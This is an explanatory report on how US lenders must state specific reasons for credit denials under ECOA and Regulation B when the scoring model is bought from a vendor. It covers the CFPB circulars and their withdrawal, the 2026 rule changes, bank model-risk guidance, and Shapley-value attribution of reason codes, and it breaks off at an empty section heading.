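# Explaining credit denials when the decision model belongs to a vendor

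## The lender's duty to give reasons and what a vendor hands over

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application for credit must tell the applicant why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty. The lender's written statement, called an adverse action notice, must give the specific principal reasons for the decision. Many lenders now buy the model that makes or shapes that decision from an outside vendor, which may keep the model's workings secret, but the lender must still explain the decision. It is hard to say, both legally and technically, how much of the model a lender must be able to see before it can honestly give reasons.

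In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies to a small bank for a car loan. The bank pulls her credit report from a bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and repayment, and sends the report and her application to a vendor. The vendor returns a score of 85 from its model, along with a few reason codes, which are short standard labels for factors that lowered the score. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 120, so it refuses her. The bank's software turns each code into a phrase and prints the phrases on a form, which the bank mails to her. Nobody at the bank has seen how the model works, and only the vendor knows how it chose the codes.

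### From the 1974 Act to the notice

Congress passed ECOA in October 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but the original act did not require lenders to give reasons. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. They also added the duty to give reasons and gave lenders twelve months to prepare for it. An applicant could sue a noncompliant lender for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

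The core of the provision has not changed since. The current text, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code, gives a lender thirty days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An applicant who suffers adverse action has a right to a statement of reasons, which must give "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

Adverse action covers more than a flat refusal. The statute includes revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms that the applicant requested. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over from the Federal Reserve Board under a 2010 law, gives more detail. Refusing to raise a credit limit counts if the customer applied for the increase, and a counteroffer counts unless the applicant accepts it. Adverse action does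 not include closing an account that is in default, declining a card at checkout because the purchase would exceed the limit, or turning someone away because the lender does not offer that type of credit. Lenders often use vendor scores to set prices and limits as well as to decide approvals, so a score that worsens the offer can also trigger the duty to give reasons if the applicant asked for better terms and does not accept the offer.

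*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with a passage from the Senate committee report on the 1976 bill. The committee primarily wanted the notice to deter discrimination. It called the duty to give reasons "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation", reasoning that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also expected the notice to educate applicants by giving them specific reasons, such as living in the area too briefly or already owing too much, instead of just "you do not meet our standards".

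The remaining purpose is to correct mistakes. If the lender relied on wrong information, an applicant who knows the reason for the denial can find the error and challenge it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which covers complex algorithms and has since been withdrawn, quotes the Senate report on this point. It also cites a 1983 appeals court decision, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, in which the judges thought the notice provisions were perhaps the most significant of the 1976 changes.

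These purposes have somewhat different requirements. Deterring discrimination requires the real reason, because otherwise a lender could hide a discriminatory refusal behind any plausible factor. Correcting errors requires detail. Educating applicants requires language that won't mislead them, and detail can mislead. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research group drafted from discussions with four large banks, gives an example. The reason "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" lets someone who never missed a mortgage payment see at once that the record is wrong. But it may lead someone else to pay the mortgage and neglect a card, when a serious delinquency on the card would have hurt her score about as much. Some banks therefore prefer a broader phrase such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

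A lender cannot omit a principal reason for a denial just because the applicant can do nothing about it. For example, a past bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, but the notice must still list it if it was a principal reason.

### What Regulation B asks of a reason

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the detailed rules. The notice must be in writing and must state the action taken, the lender's name, and the federal agency that supervises it. The lender can either give the specific reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she has sixty days to ask for them, and then answer within thirty days of her request. Lenders with no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally, and different rules apply to business borrowers. The separate thirty-day limit for the decision itself starts only when the lender has everything it normally considers, including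 reports from outside parties. The lender must be diligent in collecting these, so it can't gain time by waiting weeks to order a credit report.

A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. In the car loan case, "your score was 85 and we require 120" would breach the rule even though it is true.

The Bureau's official interpretations, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, give the standard its content. They matter in practice because the 1976 Act protects a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds the interpretation invalid. For a lender with a scoring model, the comments come down to these points:

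- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Where a scoring system produced the denial, only factors scored in that system qualify.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must give the true factor even if the link to creditworthiness will puzzle the applicant. The comments use "age of automobile" as the example.
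- It need not explain how or why the factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The sample forms in Appendix C to Regulation B list common reasons for denying credit, but a lender is not allowed to tick the closest one if the real reason is missing from the list.

Because a lender may leave out how and why a factor counted against an applicant, one that uses a vendor's model needs only the names of the factors and can leave the mechanism to the vendor. Saying less can also be safer. FinRegLab points out that some models treat both very low and very high credit use as risky, so "credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant whose score fell because they used too little. "Credit usage" alone would be accurate in both cases. But a list of the model's inputs isn't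 enough to identify the principal factors, because the lender has to know which inputs hurt the particular applicant most.

Regulation B was amended in 2026, but on other matters.

*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, lists disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes as the subjects of the new rule, which took effect on 21 July. The rule did not change the wording of the comments on reasons.

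### The score and the decision

The reasons a lender must give in the notice are often the same as those in the vendor's codes, but they can differ because the codes explain a score rather than the lender's decision. The comments discuss such cases at some length.

Many lenders combine a score with other checks. Suppose a bank approves everyone above 700, refuses everyone below 600 and has a loan officer review the rest. If the bank refuses an applicant on her score alone, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she falls in the middle band and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. At a lender where officers also review applicants who pass on score, the reasons for refusing one of them must come from what the officer reviewed. Some lenders also have rules that trigger an automatic refusal, such as one against recent bankruptcies,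 and then the notice must name that factor. A vendor that sees only the data behind its score cannot know which of these led to the denial, so the bank, which does know, has to choose the reasons.

Banks disagree about which reasons to give when they use a bought machine learning model for a "second look" at people whom their main model has rejected. According to FinRegLab, many take the reasons from the main model because the refusal came from it. Others take them from the second model because its approval would have saved the application. Both positions are arguable, since Comment 7 points to the component that the applicant failed, and an applicant rejected after a second look has failed both.

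The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate disclosure, which is easy to confuse with the ECOA reasons because it can appear on the same form. Some of Regulation B's model notices include the content for both laws (Federal Register, 2011). Under the FCRA, a lender that relies on outside information such as a credit report must disclose that it did so. If it used a credit score in taking adverse action, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

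Under the CFPB comments, disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy ECOA. For example, a bank might refuse a man with a respectable bureau score because his income is too low for the loan. The key factors that come with the score, perhaps a short credit history and a recent inquiry, may accurately explain the score, but they are not why the bank refused him. If the bank copies them into the space for principal reasons, the notice won't tell him that his income was too low.

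### What a lender buys

Regulation B's definitions have long let a lender use a scoring system obtained from someone else, but the lender must validate the system on its own data once it has enough. This validation tests whether the system predicts repayment, so a model can pass easily even if its reason codes are poor.

The products differ a good deal in what comes with them.

| What the lender buys | What usually arrives for each applicant | What the lender usually learns about the model |
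|---|---|---|
| A bureau score, such as FICO or VantageScore | A number and a few reason codes | The broad categories of data, but not the formula |
| A custom model that the vendor builds and runs | A score and reason codes, sometimes with each factor's contribution | Anything from a full list of variables and test results to a short summary |
| A fintech partner's underwriting (the partner, an online lending firm, takes the application and assesses it for the bank) | A decision or a proposed offer, often with reasons ready for the notice | Whatever the contract provides |
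| A general language model | Text, which can include a fluent explanation | General documentation from the developer, with little or nothing on credit risk |

The generative model in the last row is the unusual case. FinRegLab found that banks do not widely use such models for underwriting, because they doubt they can manage the risks. These models also fit awkwardly into Regulation B. The rule recognises credit scoring systems, which evaluate applicants mechanically on key attributes, and treats any system that is not empirically derived and statistically sound as judgmental. For judgmental systems, the comments require reasons that relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A language model may involve no such person and no table of scored factors. Its explanation is more output, and nothing in the product ties that explanation to whatever produced the recommendation.

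For the more conventional products, disclosure depends heavily on the vendor. FinRegLab reports that some vendors routinely supply definitions of their variables, the structure of the model and the results of their own compliance tests. Others give much less, citing competition and intellectual property. The framework advises banks to ask before they sign. Its questions include which explanation tools the vendor uses and whether the vendor has tested its method for generating the reasons given in notices. The advice is sensible, but it comes from discussions among large banks that mostly build their own models. A small bank has fewer staff to judge the answers and probably less power to insist on getting them.

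A vendor makes several choices before it can send a reason code. With a machine learning model, it usually starts by giving each input a share of the responsibility for the gap between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score. The reference applicant may be a real person, a constructed one or a group average. The vendor then assigns each input to a broader reason, adds up the shares under each reason, and sends the four or five largest.

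Grouping related inputs can change which reasons appear on the notice. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with eight troublesome inputs, measured using Shapley values (an attribution rule that averages an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs). Four of the inputs measure late payments on bank cards and retail cards over 30 and 90 days, with shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. The other four have shares of 0.1 each. Without grouping, all four reasons on the notice would concern late card payments. With grouping, those merge into one reason worth 0.7, which leaves room for high credit utilisation at 0.2, and for large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy at 0.1 each. The applicant learns far more from the grouped notice, although the model is the same. However, a label that covers too many different inputs will hide the one that mattered.

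A lender may have someone else send the notice. Regulation B shields the lender from liability for that party's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information on time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations. But that protection depends on the lender having the right reasons and passing them to the sender. With a bought model, the vendor gives the reasons to the lender, and the clause does not clearly protect a lender that received wrong ones.

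### One applicant, two first reasons

Suppose the woman's score of 85 came from a simple points scorecard with three factors: payment history, utilisation (the share of her available credit that she is using) and inquiries (recent applications for credit on her credit report). More points mean lower risk. She earns 20 for history, 25 for utilisation and 40 for inquiries, and the pass mark is 120. Although this model is simple and nothing about it is secret, it does not settle which reason the bank should put first in the notice.

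To name a factor as a reason for a low score, a lender has to compare the applicant with a group. Comment 5 describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can use the average of all applicants instead.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
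|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 50 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Inquiries | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 125 | 40 | 145 | 60 |

The applicant's main problem is utilisation when she is compared with people who barely passed, but credit history when she is compared with all applicants. In this example, people who barely pass tend to have weak histories that they have made up for with low balances, so compared with them, her history looks less unusual and her utilisation looks worse.

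Both answers comply with the comment, and both are accurate about the model. Raising her history points to the all-applicant average would bring her score to 115, and raising her utilisation points to the near-pass average would bring it to 110, so neither change alone would have got her the loan.

With three factors, the disagreement does limited harm because the bank can list both history and utilisation. Inquiries, however, are a minor reason under one comparison and not a reason under the other. When a model has hundreds of inputs and there is room for only about four reasons, the choice of reference applicant can determine which factors the applicant learns about.

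The comment also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these, but it doesn't define the phrase. FinRegLab describes a method some lenders use, which measures how far the applicant fell below the maximum possible points for each factor. Suppose the maximum is 60 for history, 60 for utilisation and 90 for inquiries. Her shortfalls are then 40, 35 and 50, so inquiries come first, even though she exactly matched the people who barely passed on that factor. It is hard to call this result substantially similar to that of the near-pass comparison, and not much easier to call it similar to that of the all-applicant comparison. The maximum-points method might agree with one of them on another scorecard, so a lender would have to check it on its own model.

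Lenders like the maximum-points method because, unlike the near-pass comparison, it does not need adjusting when they move the pass mark. If the bank raised its pass mark from 120 to 140, a different group of people, with different averages, would sit just above it, and the near-pass comparison might produce a different first reason even though the applicant and the scorecard had not changed. A vendor that sells one score to many lenders, each with its own pass mark, cannot make that comparison properly for a lender without knowing that lender's pass mark.

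The bank in the example cannot make any of these comparisons from the score of 85 alone. If the vendor sent the points for each factor on every application, the bank could calculate both sets of averages itself, since the comment allows lenders to do this while the system is in use. If the vendor sends only reason codes, the bank has to trust the vendor's comparison and may not know which one the vendor made.

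## What United States rules and guidance require when the model is bought

A bank that receives only a score and a few reason codes relies on its vendor for the accuracy of its denial notices. ECOA and Regulation B make the bank responsible for those notices, but neither specifies how much of the model the bank must be able to see. The CFPB came closest to doing so in a May 2022 circular, which it withdrew three years later. Since then, the Bureau has rewritten part of Regulation B, and the banking regulators have replaced their guidance on models, including bought ones. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but most of the official advice on how to check a vendor's reasons is no longer in effect.

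### Not understanding the model is no defence

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for turning down an applicant even when its algorithm is so complex that it may be impossible to identify those reasons accurately. The provisions on reasons in the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations contain no exception for complicated technology, so they apply to a machine learning model just as they apply to a points scorecard. A lender therefore cannot excuse a bad notice by saying that it does not understand its own methods.

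The Bureau then went further, concluding that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. The duty to explain denials therefore also limits which models a lender can buy. Read strictly, the statute does not go this far, because it regulates the notice, and a lender that approved every applicant using a model it could not explain would owe no explanations. But lenders do deny applicants, so the difference has little practical effect.

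The circular does not mention vendors. The Bureau was concerned with models that are hard to understand, whereas a vendor may know exactly why a score fell and decline to tell the lender. The same reasoning covers that case, since the provisions contain no exception for complexity or trade secrets, and the duty falls on the lender whoever built the model. Secrecy is probably a weaker excuse than complexity, because a lender can negotiate for more information or buy from another vendor, but no contract can make an unintelligible model understandable.

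Many lenders with complex models use post-hoc explanations to find the reasons for a denial. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward. The Bureau wrote in the circular's first endnote that these methods only approximate the model, so a lender "must still be able to validate" their accuracy, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

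That sentence comes close to a standard of access, but the Bureau didn't specify a test, a maximum error rate or a sufficient form of access. It also put the burden on lenders without saying whether a lender could meet it by reading the vendor's own test report. In the car loan case, the vendor might have checked its reason codes carefully and sent the bank a one-page summary of the results. On a strict reading, the bank has validated nothing, but on a looser reading it is "able to" validate the codes if it can ask for the tests and have someone repeat them. The wording slightly favours the looser reading, though a bank whose contract forbids any testing would fail on both.

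### A true reason can be too vague

A lender that knows the right factor can still send an inadequate notice if it describes that factor badly. The CFPB (2024) addressed this in Circular 2023-03, which it released online in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register in April 2024. Under the circular, lenders that use complex models may rely on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms only if the reasons they list are specific and are the real ones. Otherwise, the lender must change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in.

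Regulation B already barred lenders from ticking whichever listed reason came closest to the real one. The circular mainly added examples of reasons that are roughly true but still inadequate. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely be inadequate, even if the lender thinks that profession matters only because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The Bureau cites a similar example from a 2008 complaint, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used disfavoured businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

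The Bureau argues for strictness about how lenders name a factor because they need not explain how or why it counted, so the name is all the applicant has to go on. "Length of residence" is clear enough, since an applicant remembers putting it on the form. But when the model's builder collected the data somewhere else, an applicant won't guess that her shopping or her job title played a part unless the notice tells her.

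With a bought model, the vendor often chooses these labels. For example, the model behind the car loan might score occupation, and the vendor might have filed occupation under its code for income. The bank's software would then receive that code and print "insufficient income", and nobody at the bank could tell that the phrase was wrong. To catch the error, the bank needs the table that shows which inputs feed which code. The table reveals nothing about how the model weighs its inputs, so a vendor that refuses to supply it will have trouble pleading trade secrecy. But the table would not show whether occupation was what lowered this applicant's score.

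The circular is also relevant to the broad phrases that some banks prefer, such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". The Bureau objected to phrases so broad that they obscure the reason for a denial. A broad phrase seems defensible when several of the inputs it covers contributed to the denial, but much less so when one input accounted for nearly all of their effect. A bank can tell these cases apart only if the vendor sends each input's contribution along with the reason code.

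The Bureau thought similar principles apply to the key factors that lenders disclose for credit scores under the FCRA. That law defines them as the factors that hurt the individual's score, listed in order of their effect. A lender that buys a credit score should therefore be able to learn at least which factor hurt the score most.

### What the withdrawal removed

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, which are listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The Bureau now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it had less need of guidance to direct that work. Finally, it did not believe that anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them,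 because guidance is generally not binding and the Bureau would not prioritise cases against firms that departed from it. The Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would review each document, but would not rely on any of them during the review.

The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that publishes manuals for consumers' lawyers, thinks the withdrawal changed little in law. NCLC (2025) points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all stand, and that a future director could restore the guidance as easily as this one removed it. Its claim that the Bureau criticised no specific document is slightly overstated. Acting director Russell Vought wrote that much of the guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, and in a footnote the Bureau criticised an advisory opinion about fees for account information and recalled an earlier criticism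 of another about advances on wages. But neither opinion is about adverse action notices, and the withdrawal notice contains no objection to the reasoning of either circular.

The circulars were never binding. In the second, the CFPB described them as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Tracing each point to its source helps show what a lender has been released from.

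| Point in the circulars | Basis outside the circulars | Position since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders owe specific principal reasons whatever technology they use | The Act and section 1002.9, which have no exception for complex models | Binding |
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors scored, even puzzling ones | Official interpretations | In force |
| The closest box on a sample form is not good enough | Official comments on Appendix C | In force |
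| Not understanding the model is no defence | Follows from the points above, though none of those texts spells it out | An argument that a court can accept or reject |
| "Purchasing history" may be too vague | The general requirement to be specific, and an older example about bank references | An illustration without official backing |
| The lender must be able to validate a post-hoc explanation | No equivalent in the Act or Regulation B | No official backing |

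The last row is the most important loss for anyone trying to work out how much access a lender needs. The duty that remains in Regulation B concerns the result. If a vendor's codes are right, the bank's notice is accurate and complies, even if the bank printed the codes without checking them. Under the duty the endnote described, a bank with no means of checking the codes would have a problem before anyone found a mistake. A bank in that position today is taking a risk, possibly a large one, but it is harder to argue that it has already broken a rule.

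Courts can still use the Bureau's reasoning if it persuades them. NCLC notes that the Supreme Court cited a withdrawn Federal Trade Commission commentary on credit reporting as late as 2017. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also told judges to interpret statutes for themselves but allowed them to seek help from the agencies that administer them. NCLC writes for lawyers who sue lenders, and a lender's lawyer would answer that the agency no longer stands behind the circulars. That objection has some force against the endnote but very little against the main conclusion, because a lawyer can derive that conclusion from the binding texts in a few lines.

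The retreat from enforcement may matter more than the missing guidance. The withdrawal notice points to other enforcers, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the states. Banking regulators, not the CFPB, already enforced federal consumer finance law at banks with $10 billion or less in assets, which would include the small bank in the car loan case. Refused applicants also keep their right to sue, though they may never learn that the reasons they were given were wrong.

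### Regulation B after April 2026

In April 2026 the Bureau changed Regulation B itself. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposal and adopted it unchanged. The most important provision of the new rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes liability for disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a neutral-looking practice fell harder on a protected group and the lender could not justify it, or if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. Regulation B had recognised the doctrine, which it called the effects test, since 1977, but the amended text states that the Act does not provide for it. A neutral factor is now unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

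The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders can offer to disadvantaged groups.

The Bureau did not change section 1002.9, which contains the notice duty. It amended sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and the matching official comments, and determined that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements. One of the rewritten comments still requires a lender that rejects someone as ineligible for a special credit programme to notify that person under section 1002.9. The comments on scoring systems still require a lender to validate a system on its own data, which tests the system's predictions and not its reason codes.

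The amendment may still affect how closely lenders examine the models they buy. A lender that feared a disparate-impact claim had to know which factors hurt which groups and whether it could justify them, which gave it grounds to demand information from the vendor. A claim that depends on intent creates less pressure, because a lender that knows nothing about a vendor's inputs can more easily deny that it intended to discriminate. The amended rule therefore gives lenders some reason to avoid learning about those inputs, although the notice duty is still a reason to examine them.

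The first lawsuit against the rule, which four plaintiffs filed in the District of Columbia in May 2026, offers some evidence of the change. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are consultancies, and SolasAI makes software that detects, explains and reduces bias in credit models. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), both have lost work as lenders cut their demand for such services. The claim comes from parties with money at stake, and the complaint's opening account gives no figures. The claim is still plausible, because few lenders will keep paying for tests that the main federal rule no longer gives them a reason to run.

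The legal dispute is mainly about ECOA's wording. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to find disparate-impact liability in other statutes. The plaintiffs reply that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, a phrase the Court used when it recognised the doctrine in employment law in 1971. They add that Congress had that decision in mind in 1976, and that bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The Bureau accepts that the committee reports of the 1970s support the doctrine, but considers the text decisive. The plaintiffs also challenge the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis, its short comment period and Vought's authority to issue rules at all.

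The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports, so the rule remains in force while the case continues. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston in October 2026. Both suits concern disparate impact, discouragement and special credit programmes, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not change the rules on giving reasons for a denial.

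The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, warns that lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act. A mortgage lender, or a lender that operates in many states, therefore has reason to keep testing its models and asking vendors for the necessary data. A small car lender in a state without such a law has less reason to do so.

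Another rule, dated 1 May 2026, cut back the data that lenders must report on small business loans. According to the CFPB's summary page, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lenders no longer have to include reasons for denial in that data. Business applicants keep whatever right to reasons they had, but researchers and regulators lose data that might have shown, for instance, that every lender using a certain vendor gave nearly all denied applicants the same two reasons.

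### What bank regulators expect of vendor models

Supervisors also examine how banks run their business. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, replacing guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve numbers the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC published it with Bulletin 2026-13. That bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance.

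The guidance, Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has a short section on vendor products. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology that a bank would have if it had built the model itself. They maintain that the same principles apply anyway. Sound practice, in their view, includes:

- understanding the vendor model's concept, design, development data and performance;
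- having the bank's own staff or an outside party validate it;
- monitoring its results over time to see whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose;
- documenting and justifying any changes made to customise it for the bank.

A bank that did all this would know a lot about its vendor's model but might know very little about the reason codes. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and the tests they describe mostly concern whether a model predicts well. A bank can check a credit score by waiting to see who repays, but no later event reveals whether "too many recent inquiries" was the true reason for a score of 85. The guidance comes closest to this problem in a remark on conceptual soundness, where the regulators accept that for some models, using interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining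 the theory behind them. They do not discuss how a bank would know that the interpretability measure was correct.

A bank could close part of this gap by treating the vendor's explanation method as a separate model. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Attribution software, which estimates each input's share of a score, seems to fit, but a lookup table that turns code 14 into a printed phrase does not, because the definition excludes rule-based processes that don't use such theories. On this reading, the bank would validate the attribution software separately from the score and check the table as part of ordinary compliance. The regulators neither require nor rule out this approach.

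Many banks can disregard the guidance. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets and generally exclude smaller ones. They make an exception for a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because it does business outside traditional community banking. A small bank that lets one bought model decide all its consumer loans might qualify, but the regulators set no threshold for significant exposure. The size cutoff is an understandable way to spare small banks paperwork, but it mostly leaves out the banks least able to question a vendor about a bought model.

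Even the largest banks may depart from the guidance. The regulators state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An inaccurate adverse action notice violates the law, so a bank that printed a vendor's faulty codes could face supervisory action for the notices. But failure to examine the codes beforehand would not alone be grounds for criticism under the guidance, so banks are under little pressure to check them.

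Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, on the grounds that these systems are new and changing fast. Agentic systems carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. The guidance still covers other machine learning models. A bank that bought a conventional machine learning score would therefore have a page of advice on vendors, while a bank that used a general language model to assess loan applications would have one sentence, under which its existing risk management practices should guide its choice of controls. In April the OCC wrote that the three regulators planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

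### The OCC's questions for examiners

The OCC addressed part of that gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that people usually call artificial intelligence, including systems that make credit decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists the framework's six headings as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

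The OCC holds that AI does not alter a bank's legal obligations, so a national bank that uses a language model must give the same accurate notice of the reasons for denial as one that uses a scorecard. It also recognises that a system's complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and a breach harder to detect. Faced with the same difficulty in 2022, the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model it cannot explain. The OCC sets no such rule, but includes explainability among the factors a bank could weigh when it assesses the risk of a particular use, along with others such as the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision.

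The bank may also rank its uses of AI by the consequences of failure, how much of the decision it has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. This is sensible for credit, because a simple purchased scorecard that automatically denies applicants could deserve more attention than a sophisticated language model that only summarises files for a loan officer. Under such a ranking, an examiner would have good reason to ask the bank how it knows the scorecard's reason codes are right.

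It is less certain whether examiners will ask. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and the OCC tells examiners to adjust their questions to each bank's size and the system's importance. It lists vendor management among the matters they may consider. No federal banking rule requires a bank to have its vendor's test results or a record of having questioned them, but a bank that can show an examiner both will be in a better position than one that can show only a contract.

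## Theory: what makes a stated reason true

A vendor can test its reason codes only if it has some idea of what the right reason would be. Suppose the vendor in the car loan case gave the bank the model's code and training data and let it run the model as often as it liked. The bank would then know exactly how the model turned the woman's application into a score. It could still be unsure which factors to name in the notice, because "the reason" for a score has no single meaning when the model's inputs interact.

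Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Inputs to a points scorecard don't interact, so high utilisation lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points whatever else is in her file. Once the bank has picked a reference applicant, it can therefore find each factor's share of the shortfall by subtraction. In a machine learning model, high utilisation might lower the score a lot if the credit file is short and hardly at all if it is long. The reduction then depends on both utilisation and file length, and nothing in the code specifies how to divide it between them.

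### From a gap in risk to a ranked list

One way to divide the penalty is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, turned it into a procedure for adverse action notices at Wells Fargo. Their model predicts an applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. They work in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, so a higher number is worse, unlike on the points scorecard.

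The procedure starts with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It divides the gap in log-odds between her and the refused applicant among the factors. If the only factors are history and utilisation, there are two routes from one applicant to the other, since either factor can be changed first. On each route, the procedure assigns each factor the rise in log-odds that occurs when that factor is changed. These amounts are the same on both routes unless the factors interact, in which case the procedure averages them.

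With more factors there are more routes, and the general formula for the contribution of factor k is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here K is the number of factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set S, and the sum runs over every S that leaves out k, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's log-odds for a hybrid applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for everything else. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the factors in which exactly those in S come before k. The second bracket is the rise in log-odds when k joins S. The contributions always add up to the whole gap.

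The lender only needs to run the model on the hybrids. Ten factors require 1,024 runs, and Nair and colleagues consider up to about twenty factors workable. The lender then ranks the contributions and names the largest.

They tried this on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with a refusal threshold of 25% predicted risk. Their reference applicant was at the 75th percentile on every input and had a predicted risk of 1.6%. The contributions for two refused applicants were as follows.

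| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% predicted risk | Applicant with 85.8% predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balance | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilisation | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The lower-risk applicant's notice would name credit age and then inquiries, and the other's would name delinquency and then credit age. A negative contribution means the factor helped the applicant, so it can't be a reason for refusal.

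The model had ten inputs, which the researchers merged into five groups before dividing the gap, combining those that measured nearly the same thing, such as three measures of late payment. They did this partly because a hybrid with one person's 30-day late payments and another's 60-day late payments may resemble nobody in the data, and the model may be unreliable for such a person. Merging first can give different numbers from adding up the shares afterwards. For the higher-risk applicant, credit age accounts for 26.5% of the gap when all ten inputs share it and 30.2% when the five groups do. Delinquency has the largest share either way, but the order could change in a closer case.

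### What a test of fidelity takes for granted

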